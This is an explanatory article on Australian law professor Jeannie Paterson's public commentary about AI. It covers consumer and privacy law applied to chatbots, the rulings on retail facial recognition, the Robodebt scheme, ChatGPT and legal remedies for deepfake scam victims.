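# Jeannie Paterson's public commentary on artificial intelligence in The Conversation and Australian media

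## Paterson's role, her outlets and the law she explains

Jeannie Marie Paterson is an Australian legal scholar who works on consumer protection and contract law and explains to general readers how that law applies to artificial intelligence (AI). She is a professor at Melbourne Law School and a founder of the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics. Her public writing on AI goes back to at least 2018. Much of it concerns problems that ordinary people face, such as losing money to a fake video or having their faces scanned without their knowledge while they shop.

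Paterson worked on contract and consumer credit law before turning to AI. She wrote the textbook *Principles of Contract Law* with Andrew Robertson, and according to her Melbourne Law School staff profile, *Professor Jeannie Paterson*, the High Court of Australia cited her scholarship in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Her University of Melbourne directory entry, *Prof Jeannie Paterson*, credits her with 160 scholarly works, including a 2026 article on "the undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions". Undue influence is an old doctrine that allows a court to set aside a bargain one party obtained by abusing the other's trust. The article's title suggests that she approaches new technology as a contract lawyer, by first checking whether an established legal category already covers it.

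The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) brings lawyers together with engineers, computer scientists, medical researchers and humanities scholars. Paterson was its co-director by August 2021, when the Law Society of NSW's *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson* (2021) introduced her to solicitors. The law school now calls her both director and co-director. She also works with computer scientists and health professionals on a research project with Orygen, a youth mental health service, that runs until 2027.

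In 2024 she also sat on the federal government's temporary AI expert group. According to her account on the Melbourne Law School site, the group considered "mandatory guardrails", meaning binding duties for high-risk AI. The government proposed these guardrails that September and dropped them from its December 2025 plan. Paterson has therefore taken part in the government's work on new AI legislation as well as commenting on it. Her membership does not show what she advised, so the government's proposals can't be attributed to her.

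### Where she publishes

Most of her explanatory writing appears in two outlets, The Conversation and Pursuit. The Conversation is a news site where academics write the articles and, according to AIhub's *The Conversation*, professional editors help them reach the wider public. Other publications may republish the articles free under a Creative Commons licence, so a piece can appear on several sites. Pursuit is the University of Melbourne's research news website. The university has an interest in presenting its researchers favourably, but that is hardly a reason to distrust an explanation of a statute.

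Her AI work in The Conversation includes at least one article she wrote alone. *So, you've been scammed by a deepfake. What can you do?* (Paterson, 2024) explains whom victims might pursue to recover money lost to deepfake fraud, which uses AI-made images, voices or video of real people. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a research centre she is affiliated with, republished it. Some of her best-known explainers appeared in Pursuit instead, and the policy forum Open Forum reposted a number of her articles under new headlines. The table lists the main AI pieces whose dates are known. The Open Forum dates are for the reposts, so the originals may be older.

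| Date | Title | Subject | Byline and outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2018 | *How can we stop AI discriminating?* | Bias and exclusion | Paterson, Open Forum |
| 7 August 2019 | *Should we work with AI – or kill it?* | Professionals working with AI | Paterson, Open Forum |
| 23 February 2022 | *Bladerunner 2022* | Humanoid robots | Paterson, Open Forum |
| 19 June 2022 | *The uncanny valley of digital assistants* | Assistants that seem human | Paterson, Open Forum |
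| 20 June 2022 | *Life, but not as we know it?* | Google's LaMDA chatbot | Paterson, Open Forum |
| 26 February 2024 | *So, you've been scammed by a deepfake. What can you do?* | Remedies for fraud | Paterson, The Conversation |
| 23 June 2025 | *The law relies on being precise. AI is disrupting that* | Generative AI in legal work | Lim and Paterson, Pursuit |

Paterson's contributor page on Pursuit, *Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson*, also lists undated articles on the Robodebt welfare scheme and on deepfake pornography, both online by May 2024.

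Open Forum credits every article to Paterson alone, but she wrote the June 2025 piece with Andrew Lim. Open Forum ran what is evidently the same article three days later, as *The whole truth*, without his name. Pursuit attributes several of the earlier arguments to "University of Melbourne experts" rather than to her alone. The deepfake explainer is the most reliable source for Paterson's own views.

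The rest of her commentary appears in podcasts and press reports. She discussed robots in Exaptec's *Let's talk robotics with Professor Jeannie Marie Paterson* (2021), and bias and human oversight in the courts in the Law Institute of Victoria's *AI and the Legal System* (2026). Press reports are weaker evidence of her views. InDaily Queensland's *Can't place the face* (2022) reports her as arguing that no circumstances could justify a retailer's use of facial recognition, but this is a more absolute position than lawyers usually take, and the wording is the reporter's paraphrase. She has written on the Melbourne Law School site that her passion is "to demystify AI and the regulation of AI".

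### The Australian Consumer Law

Most of that demystifying draws on two federal statutes, neither of which Parliament wrote with AI in mind. The broader one is the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), a schedule to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. It applies in the same way across all industries and states, so chatbots get no special treatment. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) and state agencies enforce it together, and people who suffer loss can also sue under it.

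The best-known provision of the Australian Consumer Law is section 18, which prohibits misleading or deceptive conduct. It applies only to conduct "in trade or commerce", which covers nearly anything a business does to sell or support its products but excludes private conversation. The conduct, taken as a whole and in context, must also have led its audience into error or been likely to. The test is objective, so where a business addresses the public, the court considers how an ordinary, reasonable member of that audience would have understood the conduct. Leaving out a fact can also be misleading if the customer could reasonably expect to be told it. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that recommends appliances from a shop's own range. The chatbot need not mention that a rival sells the same fridge for less, but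 the omission may mislead customers if the shop lets them believe that the chatbot compares prices across all sellers.

The test does not depend on the business's state of mind, so a trader who acts honestly and takes reasonable care can still breach section 18. The provision protects people from being led into error, and an honest mistake can harm a customer as much as a lie. Some people who made submissions to the Australian Treasury thought this was too harsh for AI. Generative systems hallucinate, or present false output as fact, and a small firm that rents a chatbot has little chance of finding the faults in advance. The Treasury acknowledged the practical difficulty but would not reopen the rule, reasoning that a business must make sure its technology is fit for the job. It seems right that the business should carry the risk, since it chose the chatbot and profits from it, while the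 customer had no say.

Section 29 is narrower than section 18. It prohibits businesses from making false or misleading representations about particular subjects, including price, quality and the existence or effect of a consumer's rights and remedies. Courts can impose civil penalties for a breach of section 29, but not for a breach of section 18 alone. Automation has not protected businesses from liability. In 2022 the ACCC won penalties against the hotel comparison site Trivago, whose algorithm, in the Australian Treasury's description, produced outputs that misled consumers.

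The ACL also gives buyers consumer guarantees. Goods must be of acceptable quality, which includes being safe and free from defects, and must suit any purpose the seller said they would suit. Services must be provided with due care and skill. When goods have a major fault, such as one that would have stopped a reasonable buyer from buying them had they known about it, the customer may reject them and choose between a refund and a replacement. For a lesser fault, the seller may choose to repair the goods instead. Stores cannot remove these rights through their own policies.

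The guarantees for goods differ from those for services, and it is not always clear which apply to an AI product. The Australian Treasury recommended clarifying this but judged the ACL "broadly capable of adapting" to AI. In *Consumer protection law and AI*, a 2024 handbook chapter, Paterson and Maker thought consumer law was probably flexible enough to adapt but needed recalibrating, with stronger responses where the risks are significant and the consumers vulnerable. A 2026 bill now before Parliament would add a general ban on unfair trading practices, aimed at manipulative conduct, which could apply from July 2027 according to *Contentious AI*, a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison.

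### An invented example: the refund chatbot

Suppose a customer called Mei buys a $900 phone from an electronics chain. After four months the phone begins to shut down every hour, through no fault of hers, and repairs don't fix it. She asks the chatbot on the chain's website for a refund, and it replies that the chain gives no refunds after thirty days. Sprintlaw, an Australian law firm, warns its business readers about a similar situation.

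The reply is false. A phone that cannot stay on for more than an hour is not of acceptable quality, and because the failure is major, Mei may choose a refund. The false statement breaches section 18 because it was made in trade or commerce, by a chatbot the chain put on its site to deal with customers, and an ordinary customer would be likely to believe it. It also falls within section 29 because it concerned her right to a remedy.

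The chain is responsible for the statement, because software is not a legal person and cannot owe Mei anything. Neither provision depends on intention, so explaining how the model produced the sentence does not undo the breach. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, says that "My robot did it" will not be an answer. A better defence would be that the chain only passed on somebody else's statement, but Mei was asking the chain about its own refunds, and no reasonable customer would take the answer to be a third party's. That defence worked in 2013, when the High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in advertisers' sponsored links, because ordinary users would understand that the claims were the advertisers'.

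If the chain replied that she should have read the returns page, a tribunal may not accept the argument. A Canadian small claims tribunal rejected a similar one in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but MinterEllison notes that the passenger had no obligation to verify what the chatbot said. The decision was based on negligence rather than on anything like section 18 and does not bind Australian courts, but it is still a useful guide.

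A disclaimer could complicate Mei's claim for misleading conduct. If the chat window displayed the words "AI can make mistakes", a court would have to decide whether they changed the impression she took away, and small print beside a confident refusal probably would not. In a May 2024 talk advertised by the University of Reading, Paterson discussed the related question of whether disclaimers protect professional firms whose advice chatbots get things wrong. Even if a disclaimer defeated the misleading conduct claim, it could not remove the guarantee on the phone.

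The chain may be able to recover the cost from its supplier. The Australian Treasury describes a small business that pays $1,000 a month for an off-the-shelf chatbot. Because the price is under $100,000, the business generally counts as a consumer too, and it can seek a remedy from the supplier if the chatbot was not fit for its purpose. In the meantime, the business remains liable to its own customers.

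Mei's remedies are more modest than the list of breaches suggests. She is entitled to her $900, as she was before she used the chatbot. For the misleading answer, she can recover only loss that it caused, such as the cost of hiring a phone while she believed she had no claim. She also has to pursue the claim, and many customers in her position would believe the chatbot and buy another phone. Tan, Paterson and Webb (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims*, describe claims of this size as an area that the civil justice system under-serves.

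### The Privacy Act

The chain also holds a record of the conversation, so the second statute, the Privacy Act 1988, is relevant. It governs how federal agencies and larger businesses handle personal information, meaning information about a person whose identity is known or can reasonably be discovered. Most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less are exempt. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner oversees the thirteen Australian Privacy Principles, which set the rules for handling this information.

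One of these principles requires an organisation that collects personal information to take reasonable steps to tell the person which organisation is collecting it, why, and who else will usually receive it. It must do this when it collects the information or as soon as practicable afterwards. A business may collect ordinary personal information without consent if it reasonably needs the information for its activities and collects it by fair and lawful means. Consent starts to matter when the business wants to use the information for something else. The chain can use Mei's messages to sort out her refund, but to train its next chatbot on them, it needs her consent or an exception. The most common exception covers related uses that she would reasonably expect.

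A business that misdescribes what it does with data may also breach the ACL. The ACCC brought a consumer law case against Google, and in 2021 the Federal Court found that Google had misled some Android users about the collection of their location data. *They're using my face*, an early article on Paterson's Pursuit page, also treated the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a problem of misleading conduct. In that scandal, a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

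The rules are stricter for sensitive information, which includes health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. A business needs consent as well as a reasonable need for the information, unless an exception applies, such as a serious threat to someone's safety. Consent may be express or implied, but under the Commissioner's guidance it is valid only if the person understood what they were agreeing to and had a real choice. Sensitive information also includes biometric templates, the numerical descriptions that software derives from a face or a fingerprint. A shop camera that matches customers' faces therefore needs a much stronger legal justification than one that only films them.

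## 2018 to 2022: biased algorithms, human-like machines and facial recognition

In October 2018, Paterson and Yvette Maker, a colleague at the University of Melbourne, published *Why does artificial intelligence discriminate?* (Paterson and Maker, 2018), which attributes the problem mainly to data. A machine-learning system finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, so it repeats any bias in those examples. Amazon, for instance, trained a recruitment tool on the CVs of people it had already hired, most of them men. The tool learned to mark down women, along with the kinds of education and work experience more common among women, and Amazon scrapped it. Systems also fail to learn the characteristics of people who are missing from the data. The article cites an MIT study that found facial recognition less accurate on people with darker skin.

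Better data would not fix every problem the article describes. Developers sometimes ask the wrong question, as when they try to detect mental illness from social media posts, or when Centrelink, the federal welfare agency, calculated debts with the faulty Robodebt equation. Dynamic pricing, in which an online seller uses a customer's data trail to predict the most that customer will pay and charges accordingly, is a harder case. Even if the prediction is accurate, some people will pay more than others for things they need, and testing the software for errors won't show whether that is fair.

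Paterson and Maker wanted new law and a different way of designing systems. Their article, which Open Forum reposted as *How can we stop AI discriminating?*, lists legal demands that include disclosure of what data a system uses, explanations of its decisions, a right to challenge those decisions and a regulator with enforcement powers. They also proposed "universal design", which means working out early who will use or be affected by a system and involving those people in building, testing and evaluating it. They concluded that this would probably avoid the most challenging problems.

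That seems too hopeful. The article gives no example of a system that consultation fixed. People with darker skin who tested a face classifier would soon notice that it failed on them. Shoppers consulted about dynamic pricing might well object, but the company could ignore them and keep using it. A right to challenge a decision is worth more in such cases, since it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

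Paterson also argued, in a Pursuit podcast presented by Andi Horvath, that people who understand the context need to take part when algorithms make important decisions. A recruiter who sees only a score, for instance, cannot tell whether it reflects the applicant or the company's hiring history.

### Machines that seem human

In May 2022 Paterson and three colleagues wrote about AI products that imitate people. *The AI pretenders* (Paterson, Maker and colleagues, 2022) discussed digital assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, whose makers put a lot of effort into a natural-sounding voice. Alexa apparently receives marriage proposals, which it politely declines. Paterson and her colleagues worried that when a device seems friendly and people don't know how it works, they trust it too much and tell it more than they should. Open Forum reposted the article as *The uncanny valley of digital assistants*,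 and the summary on Paterson's contributor page there states more bluntly that companies make assistants seem human to encourage people to use them and to "reap data from them".

The article's main objection was ethical. Misleading people treats them as a means to someone else's ends, and a disclosure in fine print may do little if the overall effect is lifelike. A court applying section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law would also look at the overall effect. But the article concedes that nearly everyone knows Alexa isn't a person, so the voice alone can hardly be said to deceive anyone. Users are more likely to be wrong about where their recordings go and who controls the device.

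The authors had some evidence of this from a survey of 1,000 Australians. Just over half used a digital assistant or smart speaker at least occasionally. Nearly half of these users worried about issues such as the device overhearing conversations or collecting data without their knowledge. Yet 65.5% of users did not know whether they could change the privacy settings, and another 11.1% believed they could not. These early results show confusion about settings rather than the effect of a human-sounding voice. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare what people disclose to more and less human-like versions of the same device. The authors acknowledged that too little was known about how human-like bots influence trust.

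They again proposed design changes as part of the remedy. A conversational assistant could remind its owner to switch it off during private discussions or to update a password. A clunkier interface might remind people that they are talking to a machine, though it would also make the device less useful to someone who depends on speech. They wanted companies to consult users about any such change, and suggested that less trust "might be a good thing".

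A month later, it became public that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA, which was trained on human dialogue, had become sentient. Google disputed this, put him on leave and later dismissed him, according to MSU Denver's *Hello, world*. Other researchers were scathing. The AI critic Gary Marcus, quoted in Fortune (2022), said that the language such systems produce "doesn't actually mean anything at all".

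Paterson and Carmelina Contarino, a research associate at CAIDE, responded with *Is sentience really the debate to have?* According to the summary on Pursuit's *Carmelina Contarino* page, they argued that there were bigger questions about AI's "overall lack of transparency". The Alexa article helps explain that priority. Someone who confides in a chatbot needs to know who keeps the conversation and how they use it, whether or not the chatbot is sentient.

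PRISM's *The LaMDA Moment*, written three years later, regretted that so few people had engaged seriously with Lemoine's questions, and described the affair as looking increasingly like a dress rehearsal. Paterson and Contarino, who left sentience aside, were probably right about what mattered most to users in 2022. But whether a machine can suffer is a question about the machine's own interests, and telling customers more about their data won't answer it. More openness about how companies train their systems could at least help outsiders assess the next claim like Lemoine's.

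### The 2022 dispute over faces in shops

Unlike digital assistants, which people choose to talk to, shop cameras collect data from anyone who walks in. Paterson had already written about surveillance and facial data by 2022. In April 2020 she asked whether the digital monitoring that governments had introduced against COVID-19 would outlast the pandemic. Her Pursuit page also lists an article that described TikTok's capture of users' faces and voices as a cybersecurity threat to their identity. People cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password. Another article on the page argued that ethics and rights could help make online monitoring fair and accountable, a position that does not oppose all surveillance.

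In June 2022 the consumer group CHOICE published *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores*. CHOICE had asked 25 leading Australian retailers whether they used the technology, and had read their privacy policies. Only the three named in the title appeared to use it. Bunnings, a hardware chain, confirmed that it did. Kmart, a discount department store, and The Good Guys, which sells appliances, did not reply. CHOICE staff found signs at the entrances of the Kmart and Bunnings stores they visited, but thought most shoppers would miss them because they were so small. In a survey of 1,034 households, 76% of respondents did not know that retailers used facial recognition. Those who suspected it mostly, and wrongly, named Coles and Woolworths.

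In its complaint of 24 June 2022, *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys' use of facial recognition technology*, CHOICE asked the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, to investigate. The Good Guys paused its trial within days. In July the OAIC opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart, both of which had stopped using the technology by the end of that month.

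Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, described the system to the news agency AAP, whose report InDaily Queensland carried. A camera scanned each face and the software compared it with a database of people whom Bunnings had banned. Schneider said the system kept no data unless it found a match. It sent matched images to the company's loss-prevention team, who decided whether the match was genuine and whether to call the police. This gave a person the final say, much as Paterson had recommended for important decisions. The check could protect a shopper whom the software had wrongly matched, but the system still scanned every shopper's face.

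The best argument for Bunnings' facial recognition system is that a ban is of little use if staff cannot enforce it. Schneider said customers had spat at staff, punched them and pulled knives. Workers in a large store cannot memorise every banned person's face, and ordinary security cameras mostly help after an assault. Facial recognition can warn staff when a banned person walks in. Asking for consent would defeat the purpose, because the people Bunnings most wanted to find would refuse. The software also has to scan other customers to find them.

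Later industry figures support the idea that a short watchlist could prevent much harm. The Australian Retail Council, a lobby group, attributes about 60% of retail crime incidents to 10% of offenders, according to Kelly (2026), in *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*. The council's polling also found that 81% of Australians support using facial recognition to identify people who have threatened staff with a weapon. In CHOICE's July 2022 survey, 80% said that Bunnings and Kmart should stop using it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because CHOICE asked about the two chains' use of the technology, while the council asked about catching armed offenders. Neither asked people to weigh the safety of staff against the privacy of everyone else in the shop.

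Preventing violence is a weaker justification for the other two retailers. Kmart said it used the technology against crimes such as refund fraud, which rarely puts anyone in danger. The Good Guys' privacy policy mentioned security and theft, but also "managing and improving the customer experience", and it is hard to see why that would require faceprints.

### Paterson's reasons

The AAP report paraphrased Paterson as ruling out any use of facial recognition by retailers, but her quoted words were narrower: "A small sign outside a store does not indicate consent." She gave her reasons at more length in a 2023 article for lawyers, *Facial Recognition Technology Used by Private Firms in Public Spaces*. There she distinguished software that checks a traveller against a passport from software that searches a crowd for particular people, which was the only kind at issue in the shops.

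On consent, she relied on an earlier case against 7-Eleven. The convenience chain had collected faceprints from customers who filled in a survey on tablets in its stores, and a sign at the door said that customers consented to facial recognition by entering. The Information Commissioner held that neither the sign nor the privacy policy was enough to infer consent. Paterson compared this with contract law, where customers can be bound by terms they haven't read, but the more unusual the term, the more a business must do to draw attention to it. A small sign may not meet even that standard.

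Notice is a separate duty from consent, since a shop can tell people about its cameras without getting their agreement. Paterson concluded from the 7-Eleven case that a sign meant to support consent would have to be close to the scanning and clearly explain what the business collects and why. She also reported the view that even good notices are inadequate, because people lack the time and expertise to judge the risks.

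Her third concern was proportionality. She expected the test of reasonable necessity to depend on how serious the problem was, whether less intrusive methods were available and what safeguards the retailer had against bias and misuse. She took the point about safeguards from a British case, in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not checked its software for racial or sex bias. In a shop, a less accurate system leads staff to treat more innocent people as suspects.

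A retailer could in principle satisfy all these conditions. It seems likely that the paraphrase made Paterson's view sound more absolute than it was, though her view may instead have softened after July 2022.

### What the Commissioner and the tribunal decided

In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act by capturing the face of every person who entered 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and 2021, as The New Daily (2024) reported. This affected hundreds of thousands of people, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). According to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, Kind found that customers had not consented and that the signs were unclear or missing. She also found that Bunnings lacked proper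 staff training and a clear policy, and had gone beyond the minimum reasonably required to deal with crime and threats.

In September 2025 Kind made a similar finding against Kmart, which had scanned customers in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to detect refund fraud. She considered that Kmart had less intrusive ways to deal with the problem, and that scanning so many people to catch a few was disproportionate.

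Bunnings took its case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can review and replace a regulator's decision. The tribunal ruled on 4 February 2026. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) describes the appeal as partly successful. Bunnings won on the main point, collecting faces without consent. The Privacy Act allows this in a "permitted general situation". Bird & Bird's *Facial recognition and the Privacy Act* explains that the organisation must reasonably believe the collection is necessary to prevent serious unlawful activity or address a safety risk. It needs evidence for that belief, but it does not have to prove that facial recognition was the only option.

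Kind's statement for the OAIC explains why Bunnings passed the test. Bunnings faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders, in large stores full of axes, screwdrivers and drills that a customer could use as weapons. Its safeguards kept the data secure and limited how much it held. The tribunal still called the scanning "a significant intrusion" and agreed with Kind that Bunnings had not properly told customers about it. The OAIC adds that Bunnings should have completed a formal, documented risk assessment. According to iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed*, the tribunal directed Bunnings to take reasonable steps to notify people. Kind did not appeal.

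Paterson was therefore right about notice, on which the Commissioner and the tribunal agreed. The tribunal decided that Bunnings did not need consent, so it did not have to treat a sign at the door as consent. Paterson's 2023 article notes that exceptions exist, but it treats consent as one of the two key questions and never discusses the exception that decided the case. On proportionality, the tribunal considered much the same things she had listed, including the severity of the problem and the safeguards, and decided in Bunnings' favour. If she did believe that no circumstances could justify a retailer's use of facial recognition, the tribunal has rejected that view.

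Her 2023 article predates all these rulings. Two weeks after the tribunal's decision, Open Forum carried a new piece by her about discount advertising by the retailer Coles.

### Facial recognition returns to the shops

Bunnings has since expanded its use of the technology, and by July 2026 it was scanning faces in all its New Zealand stores. Bunnings (2026) announced that 69% of staff there thought this had improved safety, based on a survey of 150 people that it commissioned. This is some evidence that staff feel safer, but comparing violent incidents before and after the rollout would be a much better test of whether they are safer.

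On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would install facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, beginning in South Australia in February 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the company recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26. Bunnings says it will delete the image and template of anyone who does not match its watchlist within two seconds. Quick deletion reduces the risk of a data leak, but the Privacy Act applies even to data that a business keeps for milliseconds.

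The OAIC said it had not endorsed the plan. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch warned that employers could turn the same cameras on their workers, for example to track toilet breaks. The tribunal approved a limited purpose, so a retailer that used the cameras this way could not simply rely on the Bunnings decision.

In 2022, Coles and Woolworths were among 17 chains that told CHOICE they had no plans to introduce facial recognition. By September 2026 both were running trials, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). The OAIC expects each retailer to assess the risks in its own stores first. A supermarket that relies on the same exception will need its own evidence of serious crime or danger.

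## 2023 and 2024: Robodebt, ChatGPT and deepfake fraud

In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, reported on Robodebt, the welfare scheme that Paterson and Maker had criticised in 2018. The federal government had hoped to save billions of dollars by using software to find people whom Centrelink had overpaid. The software took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate how much benefit they were owed. Anyone who had apparently received more than that got a debt notice. Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reports that the scheme wrongly accused about 400,000 people.

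Suppose a man called Dan earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the other 13 on benefits. He reports this honestly and Centrelink pays him the right amount. At the end of the year the tax office has a single figure for his income, A$13,000. Dividing that by 26 gives A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights when he earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (a simplified version of the real test), an income of A$500 reduces Dan's benefit by A$200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights he appears to owe A$2,600, though he owes nothing.

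The calculation would have been right if Dan had earned A$500 every fortnight. It fails for people whose pay varies, including the many people on benefits who do casual work. Cressie (2023), in *Robodebt not only broke the laws of the land*, thought "flawed" was too mild a word because the scheme also broke the laws of mathematics.

Paterson wrote about the royal commission's report with two University of Melbourne colleagues. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) pointed out that the scheme involved no machine learning. People wrote its fairly simple rules, and the article described its harms as "entirely predictable from the outset". It argued that even a simple system can encode its designers' prejudices, citing the commission's account of a political culture that treated welfare recipients as potential cheats and saw the responsible minister,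 Scott Morrison, as a "welfare cop".

### Where the fault lay

The averaging formula is based on the mistaken assumption that people have steady earnings, not on a suspicion that they cheat. That suspicion is easier to find in how Centrelink used the result. It treated the average as proof of a debt and left the recipient to disprove it, which usually meant finding old payslips. Murray and his co-authors said this made many of the debts effectively impossible to contest.

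A better formula would not have helped Dan, because nobody can work out from an annual total when he earned the money. A human check would not have helped either if the officer had only the same total. The officer would have had to contact Dan or his employer, as compliance officers did before the scheme cut out that work. If Centrelink had used the same software but treated a mismatch only as a reason to ask questions, Dan would only have had to answer a phone call. The main fault was therefore the policy of treating an average as evidence, and the lack of human review allowed the error to reach hundreds of thousands of people. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* also found both organisational and technical failures in the scheme.

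In 2019 the Federal Court declared that debt notices issued under the Robodebt scheme were invalid. According to Murray and colleagues, the scheme cost the government A$565 million. They thought the best protection against a repeat was greater transparency and accountability, along with public servants willing to give ministers unwelcome advice. That fits findings by the commission that ministers did not properly ask whether the scheme was legal and that a department withheld information from the Ombudsman. But culture is hard to enforce, and it would be easier to check compliance with a rule that no agency may raise a debt without evidence for the fortnights in question.

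The authors also hoped that the government would learn from Robodebt in its consultation on safe and responsible AI. But a law written only for AI might not cover a formula like Robodebt's, which anyone could put in a spreadsheet.

### ChatGPT: "a tool but not a friend"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a March 2023 presentation, *ChatGPT, Law, Ethics and The Digital Integrity Arms Race*, Paterson asked ChatGPT how it works. Her slide shows its answer, which was that a neural network learns patterns from a large body of text and then generates new text that resembles it. This is broadly right, and it helps explain why such systems generate false information, since text can closely resemble the training data without being true.

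The answer went on to say that text generators often use recurrent neural networks, which read a passage in sequence. ChatGPT uses a newer design, the transformer, which can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. The slide has no correction, though Paterson may have made one aloud. A listener without technical training would have had no reason to doubt the answer, because the misleading sentence was as fluent as the accurate ones.

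A chatbot's fluency is not a sign that it knows the subject, but people usually treat fluency as one. ChatGPT's confident prose presents much the same risk that Paterson and her colleagues had seen in Alexa's friendly voice. Invented references increase that risk. *It's not a lie, says generative AI* (Newcomb and Bloemendal, 2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment scandal about Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and supplied fake citations to news reports to support it.

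Paterson wrote in her slides that anyone whose false or misleading information causes a loss is liable, whether or not they relied on a chatbot. This is sound advice for businesses but too broad as a general statement, because the Australian Consumer Law does not apply to someone who repeats a chatbot's mistake to a friend. She was more tentative about copyright, suggesting that using text to generate output "may be fair use" and adding "stay tuned". Fair use is an American defence, and Australian copyright law has only narrower exceptions.

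She ended by suggesting "less hype and less fear" and calling ChatGPT "a tool but not a friend". People are generally responsible for how they use their tools, so the description suits her view of liability. But four months later, the Robodebt article noted that learned models such as those behind ChatGPT behave far less predictably than programs people write. That is a reason for the maker to share responsibility, since users can check an answer but cannot inspect or repair the model. Paterson seems to have written little about ChatGPT itself for general readers in this period, and as of May 2024 her Pursuit page listed no article devoted to it.

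### Who pays after a deepfake scam?

Paterson's article on deepfake fraud, published in The Conversation in February 2024, focuses on who else should share responsibility. Earlier that month, a Hong Kong company lost HK$200 million (about A$40 million) when an employee transferred the money after a video call with scammers who looked and sounded like senior company officials. Paterson explained that deepfake scammers mostly trick victims into telling their bank to pay them, which is known as push payment fraud, rather than trying to fool the bank's security systems.

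Because the scammer has usually disappeared, Paterson considered whether victims could instead sue the platform that hosted the fake, the bank that made the payment or the company whose AI tool produced the fake. She concluded that it was unclear whether they had a right to a remedy from any of these.

Platforms describe themselves as mere conduits for other people's content. American law specifically shields them from liability for it, but Australian law does not. Paterson pointed to the ACCC's case against Meta, Facebook's owner, over cryptocurrency scam advertisements that used celebrities' images. The ACCC argued that Meta was directly liable because it had targeted the ads at likely victims, and liable as an accessory because it had failed to remove them promptly once it knew about them. The High Court's 2013 decision in Google's favour on sponsored links is an obstacle to the first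 argument.

The case is still undecided. Meta asked for the claim to be struck out before trial, but the Federal Court of Australia refused in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The accessory argument is unusual because, according to Bits of Blocks, the ACCC wants the court to attribute knowledge to Meta through its systems, without alleging that anyone there knew what each ad contained when it appeared. If that argument fails, a platform could escape accessory liability by automating its ad checks so thoroughly that no employee learns what the ads contain.

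US legal protections for platforms have not ended every claim against them. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest is suing Meta in California over scam ads that used his likeness. The Star's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026) reports that in August a judge ruled against the company for destroying evidence.

Banks had a stronger defence in 2024. Paterson cited a recent UK Supreme Court decision, which she expected to be influential in Australia. It suggested that a bank has no duty to refuse a customer's instructions even if it suspects that the recipient is a fraudster, although it may have to act promptly once someone discovers the scam. Britain was therefore introducing a scheme to make banks reimburse many victims regardless of the common law, while Australia had only proposals.

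AI companies were the hardest to sue. The law imposes no general duty of care to prevent someone else's fraud, so a victim who has never dealt with the company has little basis for a claim. Paterson noted that the EU's proposed AI Act would require companies to make synthetic content detectable, perhaps with digital watermarks, though their effectiveness was still disputed. The EU has since adopted the Act, but it gives Australian victims no right to compensation.

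### The Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's main response came a year after Paterson's article. The *Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025* requires businesses in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. It defines a scam by the deception and the harm, so it applies whether or not the scammer used AI. In May 2026 the government designated banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms (social media, search and instant messaging). Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to the corporate regulator ASIC's guide, *Scams Prevention Framework*. Until then, victims mostly depend on the older law that Paterson described.

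The Act would probably not help a company like the Hong Kong firm, which lost A$40 million. It protects individuals and small businesses with fewer than 100 employees and an annual turnover below A$10 million, and few businesses of that size could lose so much.

For the people it does protect, the framework requires much more of banks than the British court did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) summarises the draft code, under which banks would have to confirm the payee's identity before a transfer, give customers targeted warnings and limit high-risk transactions. If a customer has already paid a scammer, the customer's bank would have to ask for the money back, and the receiving bank would have to help.

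A victim who is unhappy with a firm's response can complain for free to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). Martin (2026), in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*, reports that AFCA received 6,706 scam complaints in 2025–26, 12% more than the year before. Since March 2026, AFCA has also been able to examine the role of the bank that received the money. Mallesons (2026), in *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch*, expects final rules for the new scam complaints in early 2027.

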